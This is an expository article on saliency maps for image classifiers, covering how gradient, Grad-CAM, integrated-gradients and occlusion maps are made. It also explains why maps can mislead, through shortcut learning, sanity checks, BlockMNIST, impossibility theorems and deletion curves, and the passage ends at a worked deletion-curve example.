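# Checking and correcting the saliency maps of image classifiers

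## What saliency maps show and what it means for one to be wrong

A saliency map is a grid of scores showing how much each part of an image counted towards a classifier's prediction. Researchers also call it a heatmap or an attribution map, and some papers call it "attention". It usually appears as a colour overlay on the image, with the warmest colours on the regions that mattered most. Developers use these maps to find faults in a classifier, and a doctor can use one to see which part of a scan led to a classifier's diagnosis.

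Sometimes the warm colours in a saliency map fall in a strange place, such as on a letter printed in the corner of an X-ray. The classifier may have learned to rely on the wrong feature, but the calculation that produced the map may also be faulty, or the viewer may be wrong about what good evidence looks like. Most research on saliency maps has focused on new ways to produce them, and much less on how to check them or what to do about the classifier when a map looks bad.

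### From pixels to a class

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class it covers. Most of the classifiers in this field are convolutional networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer below and produces a set of feature maps, grids with high values wherever a filter's pattern occurs. Between layers a simple function called a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer gives every class c a score S_c, which can be any number, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

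P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Training sets the values in the filters. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual method. The loss function, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the image's true class, so the loss is small when that probability is high (0.11 at a probability of 0.9) and large when it is low (2.3 at 0.1). The training program works out how the loss would change with each filter value, shifts all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many small batches of images. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network this way on 1.3 million labelled images for about 12 days.

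The loss measures how well the network predicts the label, regardless of which part of the image it uses. A network that recognises a cow from the pasture behind it can have the same loss as one that recognises the cow itself, so long as cows and pastures appear together in the training images. The pasture is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace many of deep learning's failures to shortcuts, which work on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Accuracy on ordinary test images cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. This is a large part of the appeal of saliency maps, which are meant to show what the network used.

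### Four ways to make a map

The simplest map is the input gradient. In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that close to any one image I a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Their map takes, at each pixel, the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels:

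M(i, j) = max over channels of |∂S_c / ∂I(i, j)|

One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. A high value at a pixel means that a tiny change to it would change the score a lot.

A gradient map shows how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, but viewers sometimes want to know about larger changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Real networks flatten out in the same way. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x a score of zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

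Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, usually an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two. With F for the network's output, pixel i receives

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the toy example, half of the path from 0 to 2 lies on the slope, where the derivative is 1. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the right answer. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero no matter how much the classifier depends on its being black.

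Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the network has combined edges and textures into something closer to object parts. For each feature map A_k it averages the derivative of the class score over all Z positions in the grid, which gives that feature map a single weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

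It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and applies a ReLU to the sum:

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class, which probably belong to some other class. The resulting map is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, which the software stretches over the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

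Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". On a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most, so the features that activate a layer most strongly may not be the ones that most affect the output. Occlusion measures the effect on the output directly, but it requires one run of the network per position, and the network was not trained on images with grey squares in them.

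Two other common methods, LIME and SHAP, also alter the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide credit for the classifier's output among regions of the image.

These methods measure slightly different things, so their maps differ. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means that both rank the regions in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. They counted this in Grad-CAM's favour because an older gradient method's correlation with the occlusion maps was only 0.168, but 0.254 is still weak agreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median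 rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method relies on assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless one knows the baseline or the kind of alteration used to produce it.

### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map is faithful if it marks what the model relied on, and plausible if it marks what a knowledgeable person would count as good evidence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping these two properties distinct in language-processing software, and the same distinction applies to images. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a plausible map for pneumonia, which highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease.

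A classifier can score well on chest X-rays by using signs of which hospital took them rather than signs of disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled images from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the original two. Saliency maps for that network highlighted the laterality labels, small markers that show which side of the patient is which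 and can also reveal which hospital took the image.

Those maps explain the network that identified hospitals, so they show only that a network can read the tag. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks trained to detect COVID-19 using positive and negative images from separate collections. The saliency maps often highlighted the laterality markers, so they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, the opposite swap lowered them, and swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The map was therefore faithful to the model despite being implausible, and discarding it as a bad map would have meant losing a warning that the model relied on the markers.

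The same networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Images like these can serve as a shifted test set, in which the training set's link between shortcut and label is broken or reversed. But that link can also hold at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that some likely shortcuts, such as the way patients stood for the X-ray, held in both of their collections, so some of the networks' remaining performance may also have depended on shortcuts.

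The reverse case, a plausible but unfaithful map, does harm that is harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also describe a hypothetical text classifier whose heatmap marks random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with more plausible maps and would make better decisions, even though every map is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both user performance and human ratings as measures of faithfulness. To judge a map's faithfulness by looking at it, a person would already have to know how the model reasons, which is what the map is supposed to show.

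They add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any map simplifies the model, so it will misrepresent the model's behavior on some image. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly remark that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the network, which nobody could read. A map should therefore be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

### Three reasons a map can look wrong

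Suppose a map for "dog" highlights the carpet. The network may have used the dog to classify the image, while the method wrongly assigned the credit to the carpet. The flat function above is the simplest case of this error, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that plain gradients mark irrelevant features in real images for the same reason. The solution is a better map, since retraining the classifier would address a problem it doesn't have.

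A saliency map can also be right when the model relies on the wrong thing. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the same source but less well in a later test, with 82% accuracy. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it was misclassifying female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The problem was in the training images, and switching to a saliency method that produced more plausible maps would have hidden it.

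The remaining possibility is that the map and the model are both fine and the viewer expects the wrong thing. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients credit some of the leaf's pixels. A scorer who counts only pixels on the insect would mark that as an error, but the leaf is fair evidence for the butterfly. Viewers can also have a different question in mind from the one the map answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, use the example of a husky. Marking fur texture makes sense if the question is why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but is odd if the question is why it saw a dog rather than a cat. They find no consensus in the field on which question saliency maps are meant to answer. In such cases the viewer's expectation needs correcting, and retraining the model to satisfy it could teach the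 model to ignore good evidence.

Looking more closely at the map does not show which case applies. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an unreasonable-looking explanation may reflect an error in the model or in the explanation method, and that visual inspection cannot separate the two. Numerical tests can have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either from artefacts of altering the image. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* provides a real example of this ambiguity. Grad-CAM and gradient maps of the same network both marked the lower lungs and the edge of the heart, but the finer gradient maps also marked monitor wires,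 breathing tubes and written annotations. The paper describes this as "possibly" reliance on shortcuts, which the maps alone cannot confirm. DeGrave and colleagues could say more because they changed the X-ray and observed how the prediction changed.

### The neglected questions, and what "accurate" means

In 2022, Gao, Sun and colleagues complained in *RES* that most research on such explanations is about "how to generate the explanations". They wrote that researchers seldom examine whether the explanations are accurate or reasonable, what follows if they are not, or how to adjust the model to produce better ones. A review by Nauta and colleagues from the same year supports their claim that explanations are seldom checked. Of the 312 papers it covers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence that the method worked.

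The complaint is fair, but its wording, "accurate/reasonable", conflates the two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep separate. The measurement in *RES*, which proposes a way to retrain classifiers with human guidance, shows that plausibility is the one meant. Annotators marked the relevant parts of each image. Such a region, whether a rough outline, a box or a careful tracing, is called a human mask, or in some papers a rationale. Gao and colleagues kept the part of the Grad-CAM map above half its maximum and computed its intersection over union (IoU) with the human mask, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. The score depends on the model only through the map, and the calculation doesn't check whether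 the map reflects the model correctly.

Saliency maps have been scored by their overlap with the object since they were introduced. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, and Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the same kind of task. Overlap with a box around the object is the right score for locating the object, but it became a doubtful one when the aim shifted to explaining the prediction. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains why the difference is easy to miss. When a model relies on the object, a faithful map is also a plausible one, and the overlap score looks sound. When the model relies on something else, a faithful map gets a low score, even though these are the models for which people most need a map.

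Even authors who separate the two ideas can confuse them. *Going Beyond XAI*, a later survey by Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), defines faithfulness as being true to the model's own reasoning and calls agreement with human masks "alignment". But its example of faithfulness is a diagnostic model whose explanation agrees with the medical knowledge of human experts, which is alignment.

A human mask can also be a poor guide to which parts of an image are evidence for its class. In *RES*, one test image for the task of telling nature from city shows a wild animal by water. The ordinary network's map highlights mostly the water, the retrained network's map highlights mostly the animal, and Gao and colleagues present the retrained network's map as more accurate. But they built the "nature" class from six kinds of scene, including ponds and waterfalls, and none of the six is defined by animals. Water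 is therefore a reasonable clue, though an imperfect one because the "urban" scenes include bridges. The overlap score still counts the water as a mistake because the annotator did not mark it.

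## Testing maps on models whose behaviour is known

Nobody knows in advance what a faithful map of an ordinary classifier would look like, so researchers set up cases where they know part of the answer. They scramble a network's weights, which should change a faithful map, or they build images in which only one region can predict the label.

### Scrambling the network

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. Given a photograph of a bird, it draws the bird's outline without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. A viewer could easily take such an outline as proof that the network had used the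 bird. The team proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. The tester computes a map with the trained network, randomizes the top layer, and computes the map for the same image again. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until every layer is random, which took 17 steps in Inception v3. By the end the network classifies no better than chance, so a map that shows what the trained network relied on should have changed a great deal. A variant randomizes a single layer each time and leaves the others intact.

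In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST), and trained new networks until their answers matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorising, and they did no better than chance on new images. The team then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

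To measure how much a map had changed, the team used rank correlation, once keeping the signs of the scores and once using their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. Each measure equals 1 for identical maps.

Plain input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the backward pass crosses a ReLU, which gives the map crisp outlines. Its maps did not change however much of the network the team scrambled.

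Integrated gradients maps still showed the bird after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values with the original map stayed high. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so on a black background even random gradients produce a picture of the digit. The signs carried the information about the network, so a viewer who looks only at where the map is bright would miss it.

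Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so they have little fine structure to lose.

Guided Backprop's failure was partly due to a bug in the earlier code. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that the bug had kept the maps identical when the early layers were scrambled. With their own code, scrambling the last layer still left the map unchanged. Guided Backprop therefore depends on the network, but hardly at all on the layers that choose the class.

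### Why some methods ignore the last layers

Guided Backprop belongs to a family of methods that send something other than the ordinary gradient backwards through the network. Another member, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the class score and divides it up on the way down. Each neuron passes its credit to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In a common version, the z⁺ rule, only positive contributions count. If neuron i has activation h_i and connects to neuron j above it with weight w_ij, it receives this share of j's credit:

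share_ij = max(0, w_ij h_i) / Σ_k max(0, w_kj h_k)

Sixt and colleagues show that the trouble arises because all the shares are zero or positive. Consider a toy network with two neurons in every layer, where each neuron passes two thirds of its credit to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. If all the credit starts on the left-hand neuron, as it might in an explanation of "cat", the split is 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer, 0.56 to 0.44 after two, and 0.502 to 0.498 after five. If it all starts on the right-hand neuron, for "dog", the split after five layers is 0.498 to 0.502, so the two opposite starting points produce almost the same map.

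Their theorem covers the general case. Each layer's table of shares is a matrix, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. If a matrix has no negative entries, its columns are vectors that all lie in the same quadrant. Multiplying by another such matrix produces mixtures of these columns, which lie between the old ones, so the range of directions narrows with every layer. In the limit, all the columns point in one direction, and the matrix turns any input into a multiple of the same vector. Viewers see a rescaled map, so the size of the multiple makes no difference, and the last layer can at most flip the map's sign.

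The theorem requires some conditions, such as no two columns at right angles, and convolutional layers mix credit more slowly because each filter covers only a small patch. The effect is still strong in practice. Sixt and colleagues computed LRP maps of one photograph with VGG-16, a widely used network, for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and the two maps were almost identical. On 200 ImageNet images, they compared the map for the true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way, and 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods.

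DeepLIFT was the only one of the eight modified methods they examined that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative credit separately but lets each feed into the other at every layer. The theory implies that DeepLIFT should also converge without this exchange, and it did when they removed the exchange. This is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the convergence.

Guided Backprop needs a different explanation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, so the theorem no longer applies. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, object that earlier theories each covered only some of the methods, although Guided Backprop and LRP produce very similar maps. Their own theory starts from the fact that all these methods filter out negative terms. Each neuron in the first layer has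 a vector of weights, and the ReLU outputs zero for every neuron whose vector points away from the image. Filtering the backward pass removes the remaining negative terms. The vectors that are left are scattered around the direction of the image, so their sum points towards it. For a random network with one large hidden layer, Zheng and colleagues prove that the map is approximately a copy of the input.

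They conclude that such a map shows the input information that the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. This reading is hard to apply to the random network in their theorem, which has learned nothing and still yields a copy of the image. The theorem does explain that these maps look so convincing because they resemble the photograph.

Sixt and colleagues also suggest why few people had noticed the problem. When a map looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network. The standard image collections also mostly show one object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

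### How much a pass or a fail proves

Using one object per picture can also distort the scrambling test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A faithful map of a trained network should highlight that digit, but so should a faithful map of a random network, which also responds to the digit because the rest of the image is blank. The two maps will therefore look alike even if the method is perfect. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses.

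Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged images from the whole ones. In another, they paired two small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair by the first photograph alone. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached a test accuracy of about 77%. The untrained network's Guided Backprop maps covered both photographs, while the fine-tuned network's maps covered only the espresso. Plain gradients gave the same result, so both methods pass on these tasks.

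The authors compared example maps by eye, which is enough to show that Guided Backprop is not an edge detector. This does not contradict Sixt and colleagues, who kept the network fixed and changed only the class to be explained. Fine-tuning can change every layer, including the early ones that Guided Backprop maps do depend on. A method can respond to fine-tuning and still ignore a change of class, so it may not help a user who wants to know why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

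Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attack the way the test measures change. (Several of them had also helped to introduce LRP, one of the methods that the test counts against.) The SSIM between corresponding patches of maps A and B is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ stands for a patch's mean, σ² for its variance, σ_AB for the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If one of the maps is random noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor becomes very small. A "method" that printed random numbers and never consulted the network would thus get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so some of the credit that gradient maps earned in this test may have come from their noisiness.

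Their other objection is that scrambling from the top down should leave parts of a faithful map unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, where the lake, the grass and bare skin remained irrelevant after the upper layers were scrambled.

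Strong activations also tend to persist. Binder and colleagues calculate that if every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted neuron. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a copy of a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones. The map hardly changed, which was correct because the scrambling had little effect on the network.

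These objections apply to partial scrambling and to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They do not apply when a method gives the same map for every class, because that finding involves no scrambling and noise would have made the maps less similar. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test and recommend using it only as a pass-or-fail check of whether scrambling affects the map.

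They were also troubled that the tests conflicted. On the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods in a test that blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. On photographs with one main object, a map that outlines the object can do well on this test even if it would outline the same object for any class. The two tests therefore measure different things, and a method can pass either one and fail the other.

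### Repairing the scrambling test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test. The first reduces the advantage of noisy maps. It adds slight noise to the image 50 times and averages the 50 resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the scrambled one. It also scrambles from the bottom up, so that no trained early layers can pass their features to the random layers above. After averaging, the gradient maps of the two networks looked much more alike than before, while the similarity between their maps barely changed for Guided Backprop and LRP. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed, though only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the smaller ResNet-18.

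The second version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is, before and after complete scrambling, and reports the relative increase:

(ξ(scrambled) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original), with ξ = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The program sorts the map's scores into bins, and p_i is the fraction that falls in bin i. ξ is zero if all the scores fall in one bin and largest if they spread evenly across the bins. A map of a scrambled network should carry less information and look more random, so ξ should increase if the method is faithful. This requirement is loose because it ignores where the scores lie, and a map that marked the wrong region of the original image could still meet it.

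The rankings changed considerably under the second version. Guided Backprop, which the original test ranked below plain gradients and SmoothGrad (a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), now ranked above both. No method ranked first across all the networks and datasets. As a control, the team included maps of random numbers, which should rank last. These maps ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked lower still.

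Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results after a tiny disturbance to the image or the network and different results after a severe one, and they combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1. In all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, one of the new versions beat the original. The improvement was as large as 0.14 on MNIST but never exceeded about 0.05 on ImageNet, and no version scored above 0.74. Because the tests are this imprecise, small differences in rank mean little. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so every method passes the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

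Researchers still use the test in that role. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) applied it to variants of Grad-CAM that build a map from the main patterns in a layer's activations, without using gradients. Those maps barely changed when the team scrambled the part of the network that assigns the class, because nothing in their calculation refers to the class. The team rejected them as explanations of a particular class.

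### Planting the evidence

A map that changes when the network changes may still mark the wrong pixels. To check the pixels, researchers build images in which they know where the evidence is. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) did this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One holds a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other holds a square with two diagonals that is the same for every class. A network that classifies these images well must have used the digit.

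Plain gradient maps, which had passed the scrambling test, did badly here. For ordinary networks, they marked the block with the empty pattern as well as the block with the digit. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence lies in other images. If the digit is at the bottom, the map also marks the top block because in many other training images the digit is at the top. They prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset for a network with one very wide hidden layer. Gradient maps marked only the digit for networks that had gone through adversarial training, in which the training images include small alterations chosen to cause errors.

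The leaky maps may still be faithful to the network. Because the digit can appear in either block, the network has to respond to both, and a small change to the empty block might really shift its score. In that case the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity but does not show which block gave this image its label. Shah and colleagues test the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Anyone who reads a gradient map as a picture of the evidence makes this assumption, and BlockMNIST shows that it can fail.

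The dataset also illustrates a general weakness of planted evidence, which is that the designer knows more about the images than about the network. In BlockMNIST, only the digit can predict the class, but this does not show which of its strokes the network used or how the network treats the rest of the image.

On ordinary photographs nobody has planted anything, so Shah and colleagues used retraining instead. Their measure, DiffROAR, is a variant of a method called ROAR. It keeps the fraction k of pixels that the map ranks highest in each image, sets the rest to zero, and trains a new network on the result. It then does the same with the lowest-ranked pixels and subtracts:

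DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k − accuracy with the bottom k

A positive value means that the highly ranked pixels carry more information about the class, and a random ranking gives zero on average. The team computed this value for fractions from 5% upwards on four image collections, with five runs each. For a simple network that reads house numbers, gradient maps scored above zero at every fraction below 100%. But across the four collections, the maps of ordinary networks could violate the assumption badly, while those of adversarially trained networks satisfied it fairly well. These findings on real images agree with the BlockMNIST result.

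*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests explanations on computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. The program can redraw a bird without its beak, and the change in the network's output shows how much the beak mattered to that network. The test compares this change with the importance that the explanation gives to the beak. Hesse and colleagues applied it to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The test avoids the weakness of BlockMNIST because its reference answer comes from the network's behaviour. However, cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs, and a method that does well on them may not do as well on an X-ray.

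### The same predictions with a different map

Experiments like these can show that a map fails on a particular network, but some problems follow from the mathematics alone. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021), Srinivas and Fleuret described one involving the class scores S_c that go into the softmax formula.

Imagine a classifier with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, whose scores are

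S_dog = 2x₁ and S_cat = 0

With two classes, the softmax formula reduces to

P_dog = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_dog − S_cat)))

so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, 2x₁. The gradient map for "dog" gives the first pixel a 2 and the second a 0, which is right, since the second pixel has no effect. Now add 10x₂ to both scores:

S_dog = 2x₁ + 10x₂ and S_cat = 10x₂

The difference is still 2x₁, so every probability is unchanged for every possible image. But the gradient map for "dog" now has a value of 2 at the first pixel and 10 at the second. The second pixel therefore appears five times as important as the first, even though only the first can affect the prediction.

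The trick works for any number of classes and any added function g(x). Adding g to every score multiplies every term in the softmax formula by exp(g), which then cancels. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so the two classifiers have the same loss on every image, and the loss does not favour the one with the sensible map. Integrated gradients computed from the score have the same problem. With a black baseline, they attribute 10x₂ to the second pixel. Scrambling the weights would not expose the problem, because the misleading map depends on the weights and would change with them.

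One remedy is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability instead of the score:

∂ log P_c / ∂x_i = ∂S_c / ∂x_i − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k / ∂x_i

The added function contributes the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. In the example, the second pixel gets 10 − 10 = 0. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues avoid the problem similarly in their experiments on brain scans, by explaining the softmax probability. This remedy does not fix feature leakage, which is a separate fault. Shah and colleagues found the same results when they took gradients of the loss, which a shared function cannot affect.

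How much this matters in practice depends on how large the shared term is in real networks, which the example cannot show. It does show that what the network relied on depends on whether the output being explained is a score or a probability, so a map can be faithful to the score but misleading about the probability.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A broader negative result comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024), whose theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, and linearity means that the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems also assume that the model could be any of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily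 meet. They are more specific than the summary given by Sarpong and Commey, who describe the result as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

A person who sees only the scores from a complete and linear method may be unable to do better than random guessing when predicting how the model would behave if the input were different, such as whether making a feature larger would raise the output.

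A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1, and compare two functions:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 1 for both functions. But at x = 1 the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −1, so a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers that of g. Any rule that predicts the direction of this change from the score must give the same answer for both functions, so it will be wrong about one of them. Calculating the score differently would not help, because completeness alone determines it.

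Researchers proposed both properties as desirable, and for some purposes they are. The score of 1 correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, but it is a mistake to use it to predict how the output would change if the input changed again. The plain gradient is not complete. It distinguishes f from g, but it fails on the flat function described earlier.

Under the theorems, a method that lacks completeness or linearity may still answer the question. So may a complete and linear method if the model is known to be simple, such as a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find out. For f and g, running each function at x = 1 and x = 1.1 is enough to answer the question. The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues was a test of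 this kind.

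## Testing maps by removing pixels

A saliency map ranks the parts of an image by importance. A tester can check the ranking by hiding regions, starting with the top-ranked ones, and rerunning the classifier. If those regions drove the prediction, the classifier's confidence should fall quickly. The test works on ordinary photographs and needs no planted evidence. The hard part is hiding a region without adding something new to the picture.

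### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, set out the two usual versions of the test, deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the map.
2. Set the highest-ranked batch to a constant value, such as black.
3. Run the classifier and record its probability for the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat with the next batch until the whole image is blank.
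5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means the probability fell early, so a low deletion score is good. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a high insertion score is good.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions of equal size. Map A ranks them face, body, grass, sky, and map B ranks them in the opposite order. The probabilities of "dog" might run like this:

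| Regions hidden | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is a quarter of the sum of the averages of neighbouring values:

Map A: 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.05) = 0.26

Map B: 0.25 × (0.89 + 0.84 + 0.65 + 0.275) = 0.66

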